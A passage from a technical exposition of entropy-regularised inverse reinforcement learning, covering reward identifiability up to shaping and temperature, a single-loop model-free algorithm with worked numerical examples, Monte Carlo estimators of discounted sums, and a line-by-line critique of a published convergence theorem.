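r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

If the observer knows π, τ, γ and the transition law, the only unknown on the right is V. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy does not restrict V. For any policy with positive probabilities and any function V of the states, this formula gives the only reward for which V is the value function and the policy is soft-optimal. Substituting the formula into the second soft Bellman equation turns the right-hand side into τ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(V(s)/τ), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to one. The soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so V must be the value function.

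The formula has the same structure as the one Metelli and colleagues derived for optimal demonstrators, except that log π now determines the sizes of the penalties. The reward has SA entries, but the policy has only S(A − 1) independent probabilities, so S numbers remain free.

The simplest case has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to it. The demonstrator takes the first action 80% of the time and the second 20%, and τ = 1. The formula gives r(1) = ln 0.8 + (1 − γ)V and r(2) = ln 0.2 + (1 − γ)V. The gap between them is ln 4 = 1.39 whatever V is, but V sets the level. With γ = 0.9, all of these rewards fit:

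| Choice of V | Reward for the 80% action | Reward for the 20% action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 16.09 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 9.78 | 8.39 |

With one state, the freedom is only to add a constant to the reward, which is harmless, but with more states it can change what the reward seems to mean. In the two-state example from the previous section, zero reward fits a demonstrator who chooses her action by coin toss in both states. The shaped reward fits her equally well, because shaping doesn't change the entropy, but it makes her seem to hate entering state 2.

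Cao and colleagues showed the problem in a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.95. They gave a numerical optimiser the exact policy and transition law, so there was no sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy with errors of around one part in ten thousand, but they differed from the true reward.

So the solution is unique only as an equivalence class, the set of all rewards that differ from one another by potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the distance between two rewards as the smallest distance that shaping can achieve. The result also holds for any other strictly convex regulariser whose slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, because such a regulariser gives every action a positive probability. If an action could have probability exactly zero, the expert's behaviour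 would again show only that the action was no better than the others.

Getting a single reward requires an extra rule or assumption. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) picks one member of the class by least squares, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it. The paper states that this selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. Economists have known of the same ambiguity since at least Magnac and Thesmar (2002). They usually resolve it by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. The formula for that action then becomes S linear equations in the S unknown values, which have one solution. Demonstrations from several environments can also narrow the class.

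The formula takes the discount factor γ and the transition law as given, and it produces a reward that fits the demonstrator's choices whichever ones the observer assumes. The observer therefore cannot infer the reward, the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions together from choices alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this result to Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994.

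Mathematicians usually call a problem well posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only a little when the data change a little. Entropy regularisation guarantees existence and uniqueness for every policy with positive probabilities, provided equivalent rewards count as one solution. How sensitive the solution is to small changes in the data depends on the policy. Mistaking a probability of 50% for 51% changes τ log π by 0.02τ, but mistaking 1% for 2% changes it by 0.69τ. If the driver takes the side streets every morning, the formula gives the ring road a reward of minus infinity. The rewards of rarely taken actions are therefore the hardest to estimate, and assigning a finite reward to an action missing from the recordings requires further assumptions.

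### The scale rests on an assumed temperature

Multiplying the reward r and the temperature τ by the same positive number multiplies the regularised objective by that number. The soft-optimal policy stays the same, so behaviour determines only the ratio r/τ. The driver with penalties of 1 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.106 chooses exactly like one with penalties of 9.41 and 1.88 and a temperature of 1. In discrete-choice terms, behaviour stays the same when the stakes and the shocks grow in proportion. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, lists this among the limits on what behaviour can identify.

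Most algorithms set τ in advance. This is harmless if we only use the reward to predict the same person in the same setting, but it matters if we add the reward to another quantity, such as the price of fuel, or compare two people. Suppose a second driver splits her mornings 60/40 between the routes. With τ = 1 for both drivers, the reward gap between routes is 0.41 for her and 1.39 for the first driver, so she seems to care less about which route she takes. If her τ is instead 3.4, the gaps are equal and her choices are only noisier.

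The choice of τ also affects whether a limited reward class can fit the demonstrations. Suppose an observer sets τ = 1 and allows penalties only between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap between the routes is then 0.327, which predicts side streets on 58% of mornings, so no reward in the class reaches 80%. The realisability error is 0.108. With τ = 0.1, the same class fits her choices exactly. A poor fit may therefore come from the wrong features or the wrong temperature.

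### A reward that always fits

Setting V = 0 in the inversion formula gives

r(s, a) = τ log π_E(a|s).

This reward makes the demonstrator soft-optimal whatever she was trying to do, as long as she takes every action with positive probability. It is her policy on a logarithmic scale, so an observer can compute it from her choice probabilities alone, without the transition law. At τ = 1 the driver's rewards are −0.22 for choosing the side streets and −1.61 for choosing the ring road, and they would be the same if the ring road were always clear. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, for any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, searching over the rewards τ log p for policies p in that class gives the same result as fitting p directly by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. This holds for any finite set of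 recordings as well as in the limit of infinite data.

If the reward class is unrestricted, a perfect fit is no evidence that the reward describes what the demonstrator wants. A fit is informative when the class could have failed to match the demonstrations. In the taxi study, for example, the road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them, so a policy for a single destination has roughly 600,000 free probabilities. The reward had 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns, and had to use the same weights for every destination. Almost all possible patterns of driving lie outside that class, so predicting real trips with it is some evidence that the features matter to drivers.

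A small class doesn't always remove the shaping ambiguity, however. With linear features, the weights are unique for a given τ exactly when no combination of the features, apart from zero, is itself a shaping term. The driver's two features fail this test. Her 80/20 split gives one equation,

0.327 × (jam penalty) − 0.9 × (side-street penalty) = 1.39τ,

and raising the jam penalty by 2.75 and the side-street penalty by 1 leaves the left side unchanged. At τ = 1, a jam penalty of 4.24 with no objection to side streets fits her as well as penalties of 9.41 and 1.88. Watching her after the city widens the ring road would supply a second equation, with 0.082 in place of 0.327.

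## How can the reward be learned without knowing the transition probabilities?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the transition probabilities only to compute averages over trajectories, such as the reward a policy earns and the amount of each feature it collects. An observer who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate these averages by running policies in the environment. Renard and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm for entropy-regularised demonstrators and linear rewards. At each step, the algorithm compares the features its own policy collects with those the demonstrator collected, and adjusts the reward weights to reduce the difference.

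### The objective and its gradient

Let r_w be the reward w · φ(s, a). Renard and colleagues allow any weights whose absolute values add up to at most one (in symbols, ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1) and look for those that minimise the demonstrator's regularised suboptimality:

min over ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 of max over π of [ J_τ(r_w, π) − J_τ(r_w, π_E) ].

If H(π) is the discounted causal entropy of a policy, then J_τ(r_w, π) = w · σ(π) + τH(π), and the bracket becomes

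w · (σ(π) − σ(π_E)) + τH(π) − τH(π_E).

The last term depends on neither w nor π, so the observer can drop it and doesn't need to estimate how random the demonstrator is.

Let F(w) be the inner maximum and π_w the soft-optimal policy for r_w. If the weights change to w′, the policy π_w is still available, so the new maximum is at least what π_w achieves:

F(w′) ≥ F(w) + (w′ − w) · (σ(π_w) − σ(π_E)).

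The right-hand side is a plane that touches F at w and never rises above it. F is therefore convex, which means that gradient descent can't get stuck in a merely local minimum. Because the soft-optimal policy is unique, there is only one such plane at each w, and its slope is the gradient:

∇F(w) = σ(π_w) − σ(π_E).

This is the learner's feature expectation minus the demonstrator's. It contains no derivative of the policy because π_w is optimal, so small changes to it have no first-order effect on the value.

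In the game between the policy player and the reward player, the reward player moves the weights against this gradient. If the learner spends more time in jams than the demonstrator did, the reward player lowers the weight on jams and the policy player starts to avoid them. The game settles when the feature expectations match or when the limit on the weights prevents further change.

The driver in this example uses the side streets on 80% of mornings, whereas a learner with zero reward chooses each road half the time. The feature expectations for jams and side streets are (0.164, 0.45) for the learner and (0.065, 0.72) for the driver, which gives a gradient of (0.098, −0.27). A descent step therefore lowers the weight on jams and raises the weight on side streets. Because the learner can only use one road more by using the other less, every later gradient is also a multiple of (0.327, −0.9),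 and weights that start at zero remain multiples of it. At τ = 0.1 they settle at −0.049 for jams and +0.136 for side streets.

These weights reproduce her 80/20 split exactly, but they imply that she enjoys side streets. Many weight vectors fit the split, and gradient descent starting from zero reached the shortest one.

### The algorithm

The algorithm first averages the discounted feature sums of the demonstrations to get an estimate σ̂_E. It starts with weights w₀ = 0 and an initial policy π₀, which could be uniform. Iteration t has four steps:

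1. For every state and action, estimate Q_t(s, a), the regularised value of taking action a in state s and then following π_t, under the current reward.
2. Set the next policy to π_{t+1}(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q_t(s, b)/τ).
3. Run π_t from the starting distribution and estimate its feature expectation, σ̂_t.
4. Move the weights to w_t − η(σ̂_t − σ̂_E), where η is the step size. If the result breaks the limit ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, replace it with the nearest weights that respect the limit.

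After the last iteration the algorithm returns the average of the rewards it has passed through.

Steps 1 and 2 are one round of soft policy iteration. In each state, the softmax in step 2 maximises the expected value of Q_t(s, a) plus τ times the entropy of the action distribution. Following it for one step and then returning to π_t is therefore at least as good as following π_t throughout. Applying the same argument at each later step shows that following the new policy throughout is also at least as good. If the reward stayed fixed, repeating these two steps would lead to the soft-optimal policy.

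Projection replaces the weights with the nearest allowed ones. For this limit, it moves all the weights towards zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero, until their absolute values add up to one. For example, (0.6, −0.6) becomes (0.5, −0.5), and (1.2, −0.1) becomes (1, 0).

The average of the weight vectors is a safe output because F is convex. Its suboptimality is at most the average suboptimality of the individual vectors, so an upper bound on their average suboptimality also holds for the output.

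An earlier version comes from Renard (2023), in *Provable Convergence Guarantees for Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis on the harder problem where the learner must also obey known constraints, such as speed limits. The thesis updates the policy by a natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that adjusts for how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. In a table of states and actions, the new policy is proportional to

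π_t(a|s)^(1 − ατ) · exp(αQ_t(s, a)),

where α is the policy step size. At α = 1/τ the old policy drops out and the update is exactly soft policy iteration. A smaller α keeps part of the old policy, which softens the effect of a bad estimate of Q. The thesis algorithm returns its final weights and not their average.

### A worked example

The smallest useful case has one state, two actions and γ = 0, so only the immediate reward matters. The demonstrator takes the first action 80% of the time. Each action has its own feature, so the reward weights are the rewards of the two actions. With γ = 0, Q equals the reward, and a feature expectation is the pair of action probabilities. Let τ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, and suppose the learner computes everything exactly.

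At the start the weights are zero and the policy is uniform. The gradient is (0.5 − 0.8, 0.5 − 0.2) = (−0.3, 0.3), so the weights move to (0.15, −0.15). In the same iteration the policy updates using the old reward, which was zero, so it stays uniform. The next gradient is therefore the same, and the weights move to (0.30, −0.30). The policy now updates using the previous weights, (0.15, −0.15), which give a reward gap of 0.30 between the two actions, so the learner chooses the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.30/0.5)) = 0.646.

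| Iteration | Weights | Learner's probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| 1 | (0.150, −0.150) | 0.500 |
| 2 | (0.300, −0.300) | 0.646 |
| 3 | (0.377, −0.377) | 0.769 |
| 4 | (0.393, −0.393) | 0.819 |
| 5 | (0.383, −0.383) | 0.828 |
| 9 | (0.347, −0.347) | 0.803 |

At the fixed point, the learner also takes the first action 80% of the time, which requires a reward gap of τ ln 4 = 0.69, or weights of (0.347, −0.347). The weights overshoot these values because the policy responds to the previous reward. When the policy's probability of taking the first action reaches 0.769, the weights are already too large, but they keep growing because the probability is still below 0.8. Near the fixed point, this lag also halves the largest step size for which the weights settle, from about 3.1 to about 1.6.

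In this noiseless example, the average is a worse answer than the last iterate. The average gap is 0.61 after ten iterates and 0.68 after a hundred, because the average still includes the early guesses. Averaging becomes useful when the learner has to sample. If the learner estimates its own feature expectation from a single action, σ̂_t is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the first weight either falls by 0.1 or rises by 0.4. With a fixed step size, the weights never stop fluctuating, but much of the noise cancels in their average.

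At τ = 1, the limit on the weights would stop them at (0.5, −0.5), a gap of 1, but matching the demonstrator requires a gap of 1.39.

### Why the weights need a limit

Without the limit, the problem may have no solution when the observer has only a few recordings. Suppose the driver's records cover five mornings, four on the side streets and one on the ring road, where she met a jam that lasted one step. The average of the recorded features is (0.18, 0.72), though her true feature expectation is (0.065, 0.72). No policy can match the recorded average, because taking the ring road often enough to meet that much traffic would mean spending less time on the side streets.

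The reward player can exploit this mismatch. If it raises the weight on jams by 0.9 and the weight on side streets by 0.327, every policy gains 0.295, but the recorded average gains 0.398. The estimated suboptimality therefore falls by 0.103 each time the reward player makes this change, without limit.

With ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 and τ = 0.1, the fitted weights are about +0.66 for jams and +0.34 for side streets, so the best fit to the records is a driver who likes traffic jams. If the ring road had been clear on that one morning, the fitted weights would have been −0.88 and −0.12, describing a driver who dislikes both. The two sets of weights predict fairly similar behaviour, with side streets taken on 71% and 85% of mornings respectively, but whether the driver appears to like jams depends entirely on the traffic that morning.

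Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it scores only her choices. It would predict side streets on 80% of mornings in both cases. To compare the two methods, take one recorded trajectory and add up the discounted log-probabilities of its actions. With log π_w(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ, this gives

τ Σₕ γʰ log π_w(aₕ|sₕ) = Σₕ γʰ r_w(sₕ, aₕ) − V(s₀) + Σₕ γʰ⁺¹ ( E[V(s′) | sₕ, aₕ] − V(sₕ₊₁) ).

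The first two terms on the right, with their signs reversed, are the min-max objective evaluated on this trajectory. The last sum is the demonstrator's luck, the difference between the expected value after each action and the value of the state she reached. It averages to zero over many trajectories and is exactly zero if transitions are deterministic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove the corresponding result for tasks of fixed length. The two methods agree in the limit of infinite data, and on any finite set of recordings if transitions are deterministic.

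### Estimating discounted sums from finite runs

Both Q and the feature expectation are infinite discounted sums, but a learner can only run a policy for a finite time. One option is to stop every run after a fixed number of steps H. This biases the estimate, because it always omits the terms after step H. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the true sum is 10, and a run of 20 steps misses 12% of it. Renard's thesis uses a fixed H despite this bias because it simplifies the implementation.

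The alternative is to stop at a random time. After each step, the learner continues with probability γ and stops otherwise, and it adds up the rewards without discounting them. The number of the last step, T, then has a geometric distribution, Pr(T = t) = (1 − γ)γᵗ. Paternain, Bazerque and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a short proof that this works. The reward at step t enters the sum only if the run lasts that long, which has probability Pr(T ≥ t) = γᵗ. So the expected total is

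E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ] = Σₜ Pr(T ≥ t) E[rₜ] = Σₜ γᵗ E[rₜ],

which is the discounted sum. In effect, the chance of stopping does the discounting. The same method estimates a feature expectation if the learner adds up features instead of rewards. The last state-action pair of such a run is also a random draw from the occupancy measure, because the run ends at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ.

At γ = 0.9, a run visits ten state-action pairs on average, including the first. The estimate from a single run is very noisy. With a reward of 1 at every step, for example, the estimate is the length of the run, which has mean 10 and standard deviation 9.5.

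In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) reduce the noise by splitting the discount in two. They continue each run with probability √γ after every step, and also discount the reward at step t by γ^(t/2). The probability of reaching step t is γ^(t/2) as well, so the two multiply to γᵗ and the estimate remains unbiased. It is also bounded, and at γ = 0.9 it can never exceed 19.5 times the largest reward. In the constant-reward example, the standard deviation falls to 5.5. Averaging two ordinary runs, which takes about as many steps as one of these longer runs, would reduce it only to 6.7.

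The indexing of these sums is easy to get wrong, partly because some authors start the geometric distribution at 0 and others at 1. With T starting at 0 and (s₀, a₀) = (s, a), a correct estimate of the regularised Q is

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ from h = 1 to T of [ r(sₕ, aₕ) + τℋ(π(·|sₕ)) ].

The first action is fixed, so it has no entropy bonus. If T is 0, the sum is empty and the estimate is r(s, a).

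The formula that Renard and colleagues print starts its sum one step too early. If the first term of the sum belongs to the starting pair, the formula counts r(s, a) twice. If it belongs to the next pair, the formula gives every later term 1/γ times its proper weight. With a reward of 1 at every step, no entropy bonus and γ = 0.9, either reading gives an average of 11, but the true value is 10. Counting r(s, a) twice would also change the recovered reward. In the one-state example, the learner would reach the 80% frequency with a reward gap of 0.35 instead of 0.69.

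Starting the sum at h = 1 corrects the error. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), which Renard and colleagues cite for the estimator, counts each reward once from the starting pair onwards, and *PC-PG* (2020) does the same. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) starts T at 1 and uses only the state reached at time T. It therefore multiplies the expected reward there by γ/(1 − γ) before adding r(s, a). In the constant-reward example, this gives the correct value, 1 + 9 = 10.

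Paternain and colleagues make a different mistake by multiplying the sum by 1 − γ, although their own definition of Q has no such factor. This does little harm in their method, where Q only scales the length of a gradient step. In a softmax, however, dividing Q by ten would have the same effect on the policy as multiplying the temperature by ten.

An unbiased estimate of Q doesn't give an unbiased policy, because the softmax is not linear. Suppose the true gap in Q between two actions is 0.69 and τ = 0.5, so the learner should take the better action 80% of the time. If the estimated gap is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the resulting policies take that action 99.5% or 7% of the time, or 53% on average. Averaging several runs for each estimate of Q reduces this error.

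### One loop or two

The exact gradient at w requires the soft-optimal policy for w. A double-loop method computes that policy to high accuracy before each weight update. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm and the method of Abbeel and Ng both work like this. The outer loop is then ordinary gradient descent or something close to it, which makes the method easy to analyse, but the inner loop takes a lot of computation. At γ = 0.9, reducing the error in Q a thousandfold can take 66 rounds of soft policy iteration per weight update, and most of this work computes policies for rewards that the algorithm is about to discard.

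Renard and colleagues use a single loop, with one policy update for each reward update. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) describes a similar method for maximum likelihood. This method evaluates the current policy, improves it once, samples a trajectory from the demonstrations, and then updates the reward parameters. Like Renard and colleagues, the paper argues that solving the inner problem completely every time is redundant. It also explains that such methods are harder to analyse because the direction of the reward update can be far from the true gradient when the policy is far from optimal for the current reward.

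The worked example has a mild version of this error. At iteration 1, the soft-optimal policy for the current weights takes the first action with probability 0.646, but the learner's policy still takes it with probability 0.5. As a result, the learner's gradient in the first weight is −0.300, while the true gradient is −0.154. With γ = 0, a single policy update solves the planning problem, so the one-step lag is the only source of error. With longer horizons, the policy also carries over errors from incomplete planning for earlier rewards.

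A single loop can still work if the reward changes slowly. Each policy update brings the policy closer to the current optimum, and each small reward update moves that optimum only a little, so the policy can stay close to it. Convergence proofs for single-loop methods therefore tie the reward step size to the speed of the policy updates. Renard describes work on constrained reinforcement learning that takes a middle course, with several policy steps for each update of the constraint weights. This gives a faster guaranteed rate but is more complicated to implement.

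### What "model-free" leaves open

An algorithm is model-free if it is neither given the transition probabilities nor estimates them, wherever its samples come from. The algorithm of Renard and colleagues needs a generative model, which it uses in every iteration to estimate Q for every state-action pair, even those its policy almost never reaches. With 100 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, one run per pair takes about 4,500 environment samples per iteration. Renard and colleagues don't multiply by the number of pairs in their sample count.

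Precise estimates cost far more. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also uses a generative model, with runs of fixed length H. To control the error for all pairs at once with probability 1 − δ, it asks for at least

(γ^(−2H)/2) · log(2SA/δ)

runs from each pair. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard concentration bound then puts every estimate of Q within 2γ^H/(1 − γ) of the truth. With the same 500 pairs, H = 20 and δ = 0.05, this means 335 runs per pair, or more than three million transitions, for an error of up to 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many runs, each about twice as long.

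Ordinary interaction is a weaker form of access. The learner starts where the environment puts it and can reach other states only by acting. To learn what happens in a jam, for instance, it has to leave home, take the ring road and meet one. If it takes the ring road on 20% of mornings, it meets a jam on 4% of all mornings, or one in 25 on average. A generative model would let it start in the jam every time.

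The learner's feature expectation can be estimated using only runs from the usual starting distribution, so interaction is enough for this half of the algorithm. The policy update is harder because it needs Q at every state-action pair. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* assumes that the learner can start from one fixed distribution over these pairs, follow any policy, and stop at any time. Each run continues for a geometrically distributed number of steps to select a pair, then for a second such number to estimate Q at that pair. The two stages together take 2/(1 − γ) steps on average. Zhang and colleagues do the same from a single starting state. This gives estimates of Q at the pairs the policy visits, with each pair sampled in proportion to how often the policy visits it.

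A policy gradient method needs estimates only for the state-action pairs it visits, since its gradient is an average over those pairs. Tabular soft policy iteration needs an estimate for every pair, because the softmax has no entry for a pair without one. Replacing the generative model with interaction therefore requires either a policy that explores every state or a function that extends the estimates from visited pairs to the rest.

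Learners can also reuse their experience instead of starting new runs for every estimate. Temporal-difference learning, for example, keeps an estimate of Q and corrects it after each transition, using its estimate of the next state's value. Zhang and colleagues point out that this uses samples more efficiently, but makes the estimates biased and the errors in successive updates correlated. In 2019 they called analysing that combination an open and challenging problem.

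The most restrictive case is fixed data, where the observer has only recordings and can't try out actions. The demonstrator's feature expectation is still easy to estimate, but the learner's is not, because it depends on what would happen under a different policy. If the driver takes the side streets every morning, her records don't show how often the ring road jams.

If the demonstrator sometimes takes each road, the observer can reweight the records to match a different learner. If she takes the ring road on 20% of mornings and the side street on 80%, and the learner splits its mornings evenly, each recorded ring-road morning counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each side-street morning 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. This is model-free, but the weights multiply along a trajectory. After 20 choices with a ratio of 2.5 each, a single recording has a weight of about 90 million, and a few recordings dominate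 the estimate. Many methods for fixed data therefore estimate the transition law from the records and plan in the estimated environment, so they are no longer model-free.

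## What does the convergence theorem say, and does its proof hold?

Renard and colleagues state two results about their single-loop algorithm. Theorem 4.3 bounds the demonstrator's suboptimality under the recovered reward, and Corollary 4.7 bounds the distance between the demonstrator's policy and the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Most of the proof is correct, but Theorem 4.3 is false as stated because its bound omits the number of demonstrations, and one lemma mishandles sampling noise. Both errors can be fixed, but the fixes require more demonstrations and samples.

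### The two guarantees

Write Δ(w) for the demonstrator's regularised suboptimality under the weights w, and w̄ for the average of the weights over T iterations. Theorem 4.3 has the form

E[Δ(w̄)] ≤ min over ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 of Δ(w) + O(γ^H) + O(1/√T).

The first term on the right is the realisability error. The second comes from cutting off each demonstration after H steps, and the third from stopping after T iterations. O(1/√T) means at most a constant times 1/√T, where the constant may depend on the discount factor, the temperature and the size of the problem.

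If the first two terms are negligible, reaching a suboptimality of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations. Each iteration uses a fixed number of runs with an average length of 1/(1 − γ), so the expected number of environment samples is also O(1/ε²). Corollary 4.7 gives a bound of O(1/ε⁴) samples for bringing the soft-optimal policy for w̄ within ε of the demonstrator's policy in total variation distance.

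Each condition behind these results has a particular job:

- The reward is linear in bounded features, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most one. Linearity makes Δ convex in the weights. The bounds keep rewards, values and gradients from growing without limit. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, for example, every reward lies between −1 and 1.
- The temperature is positive. Each reward then has a single optimal policy, and a small change of reward changes that policy only a little.
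- The learner has a generative model, which supplies the estimates of Q.
- The discount factor is below one. Old errors in the policy then fade, and the missing end of a recording matters little. With features between 0 and 1, a recording of H steps misses at most γ^H/(1 − γ) of any feature. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.05 for 50 steps and 0.0003 for 100.
- The recordings are independent and all come from the same policy, so their average estimates the demonstrator's feature expectation.

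The theorem doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal for any reward in the class. If she isn't, the realisability error is positive, and running more iterations doesn't remove it.

### A demonstrator whom no allowed reward fits

Consider a demonstrator in a problem with one state and two actions, each with its own feature, who chooses the first action 90% of the time. At τ = 1 she is soft-optimal only if the first action's reward exceeds the second's by ln 9 ≈ 2.20. But the limit on the weights allows a gap of at most 1, for instance with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Under the best reward in the class, a soft-optimal demonstrator would therefore take the first action 73% of the time.

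Her suboptimality under that reward is the temperature times the KL divergence between her choices and the prediction:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.731) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.269) = 0.088.

This is the loss from one choice. If she returns to the same state forever and γ = 0.9, the total discounted loss is ten times as large, 0.88.

As with the driver, a lower temperature removes the error, because at any τ below 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455 the class contains a reward that fits this demonstrator exactly.

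### How the proof works

The learner updates its policy only once per iteration, so π_t lags behind the optimal policy for the current weights w_t. The proof shows that this lag stays small and that the reward player does nearly as well as if it had used the best weights from the start. By averaging the weights, the proof then combines these two results into a bound on the suboptimality.

Define the lag as the largest shortfall, over all states, between the value of π_t and the best regularised value under the current reward. If the reward stayed fixed and the learner knew Q exactly, one round of soft policy iteration would multiply the lag by at most γ. The reward also moves, however. If no entry of the reward changes by more than d, the best value and the value of the current policy each change by at most d/(1 − γ). Therefore

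lag at t + 1 ≤ γ × (lag at t) + 2d/(1 − γ).

After many iterations, the lag is at most 2d/(1 − γ)², where d is the most the reward can move per iteration. At γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, the lag is at most 0.2, where values can range from about −10 to 10. Since d is proportional to the step size η, smaller reward steps keep the policy closer to the optimum. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) supplies the lemmas for a fixed reward and exact values, and Renard and colleagues extend them to a moving reward and sampled values.

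The reward player's side uses a standard argument about online gradient descent. Let g_t be the gradient at iteration t, which is the learner's feature expectation minus the demonstrator's, and let w be any fixed weights that respect the limit. Projecting onto the allowed set can't increase the distance to w, so

‖w_{t+1} − w‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w‖² − 2η g_t · (w_t − w) + η²‖g_t‖².

Adding this up over all iterations cancels the intermediate distances. The weights start at zero and w has length at most one. If no gradient is longer than G, this leaves

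(1/T) Σₜ g_t · (w_t − w) ≤ 1/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

The left side is the average regret, or how much worse the changing weights did than w would have done against the same policies. As the step size η increases, the last term grows and the term before it shrinks. Setting η = 1/(G√T) balances them and gives an average regret of at most G/√T. With this step size, the reward also changes by an amount proportional to 1/√T per iteration, so the lag shrinks at the same rate.

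To combine the two parts, let L(w, π) be the regularised value of π minus that of the demonstrator under the weights w. Then Δ(w) is the maximum of L(w, π) over all policies. If w* is the best weight vector in the class,

Δ(w̄) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ Δ(w_t)

≤ (1/T) Σₜ L(w_t, π_t) + average lag

≤ (1/T) Σₜ L(w*, π_t) + average regret + average lag

≤ Δ(w*) + average regret + average lag.

The first line uses convexity, and the next two use the definitions of lag and regret. The last line holds because no π_t can do better under w* than the best policy for w*. Since Δ(w*) is the realisability error, this is the theorem without the cut-off term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general form of the combining step in 2026, showing that in any such game with a convex class of rewards, the averaged reward's error is at most the two players' total regret divided by the number of rounds.

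The constants in such a bound can be large. With two features between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and exact computation, the average regret is at most 14/√T, while the lag can reach 283/√T. The bound therefore guarantees a total below 0.1 only after almost nine million iterations. The algorithm will usually need far fewer, because the bound covers a worst case in which the reward moves as fast as it can at every step and always in the least favourable direction.

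### From suboptimality to distance between policies

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q over actions is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|.

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions. For example, an 80/20 split between two actions is 0.2 away from a 60/40 split.

Corollary 4.7 follows from the theorem by the identity equating the demonstrator's suboptimality with τ times a discounted KL divergence. The identity goes back to the "soft sub-optimality lemma" in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), where it helps show how fast a policy approaches the soft optimum under a fixed reward. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the identity to the demonstrator's policy instead of the learner's, and lets the reward vary.

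Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV(p, q) is at most √(KL(p‖q)/2). Apply it in each state, and average over states in proportion to the discounted time the demonstrator spends there. Since the square root is concave, the average distance is at most the square root of the average:

average TV ≤ √( (1 − γ) Δ(w̄) / (2τ) ).

A distance of ε therefore requires a suboptimality proportional to ε², which makes the theorem's sample count scale as 1/ε⁴. Because of the weighting, the bound gives little information about states the demonstrator rarely visits.

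Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight here. If the demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability and the recovered reward predicts a 60/40 split, the distance is 0.1 and the suboptimality is 0.020τ. If it predicts a 51/49 split, the distance is ten times smaller and the suboptimality is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0002τ. So if the fourth power is too pessimistic, the looseness must come from the theorem's rate of convergence.

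Low suboptimality can also coexist with very poor predictions. Suppose there is one state, γ = 0 and τ = 0.01, and the demonstrator takes the first of two actions 99% of the time. Under zero reward she looks almost optimal, because the bonus for randomness is so small that her suboptimality is only 0.01 × 0.637 = 0.0064. But the soft-optimal policy for zero reward takes each action half the time, which is 0.49 away from her policy in total variation. If the first action is worth 1 more to her than the second, an assistant that followed this policy would lose about 0.5 per choice on average. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 at this temperature, the suboptimality would have to fall below 0.00005.

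A small total variation distance, by contrast, limits the difference in value under every bounded reward, including rewards outside the class. In one state with rewards between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.01 can change the expected reward of a choice by at most 0.01. The effect can grow over longer horizons, because one different action may lead to worse states for a long time. The limit is then the average distance divided by (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, where values range from 0 to 10, an average distance of 0.01 could lower the value by as much as 1.

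This protection isn't always necessary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider the largest difference in value over rewards in the class, which is an integral probability metric. If two actions have identical features, moving probability from one to the other changes the total variation distance but not this metric. When the true reward is in the class, matching the demonstrator on this metric is enough to match her performance. Total variation matters if the features may have missed something she cares about.

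Corollary 4.7 also needs a class that fits the demonstrator. For the 90/10 demonstrator at τ = 1, the closest prediction in the class is 73/27, so the distance can't fall below 0.17.

### Later versions of the paper

The paper was peer reviewed and appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in December 2024. Its record at EPFL, the university in Lausanne where the research took place, lists no correction, and the March 2025 version still contains the three problems below. These problems come from a line-by-line check of the argument rather than from published criticism, so each has an example small enough to verify by hand.

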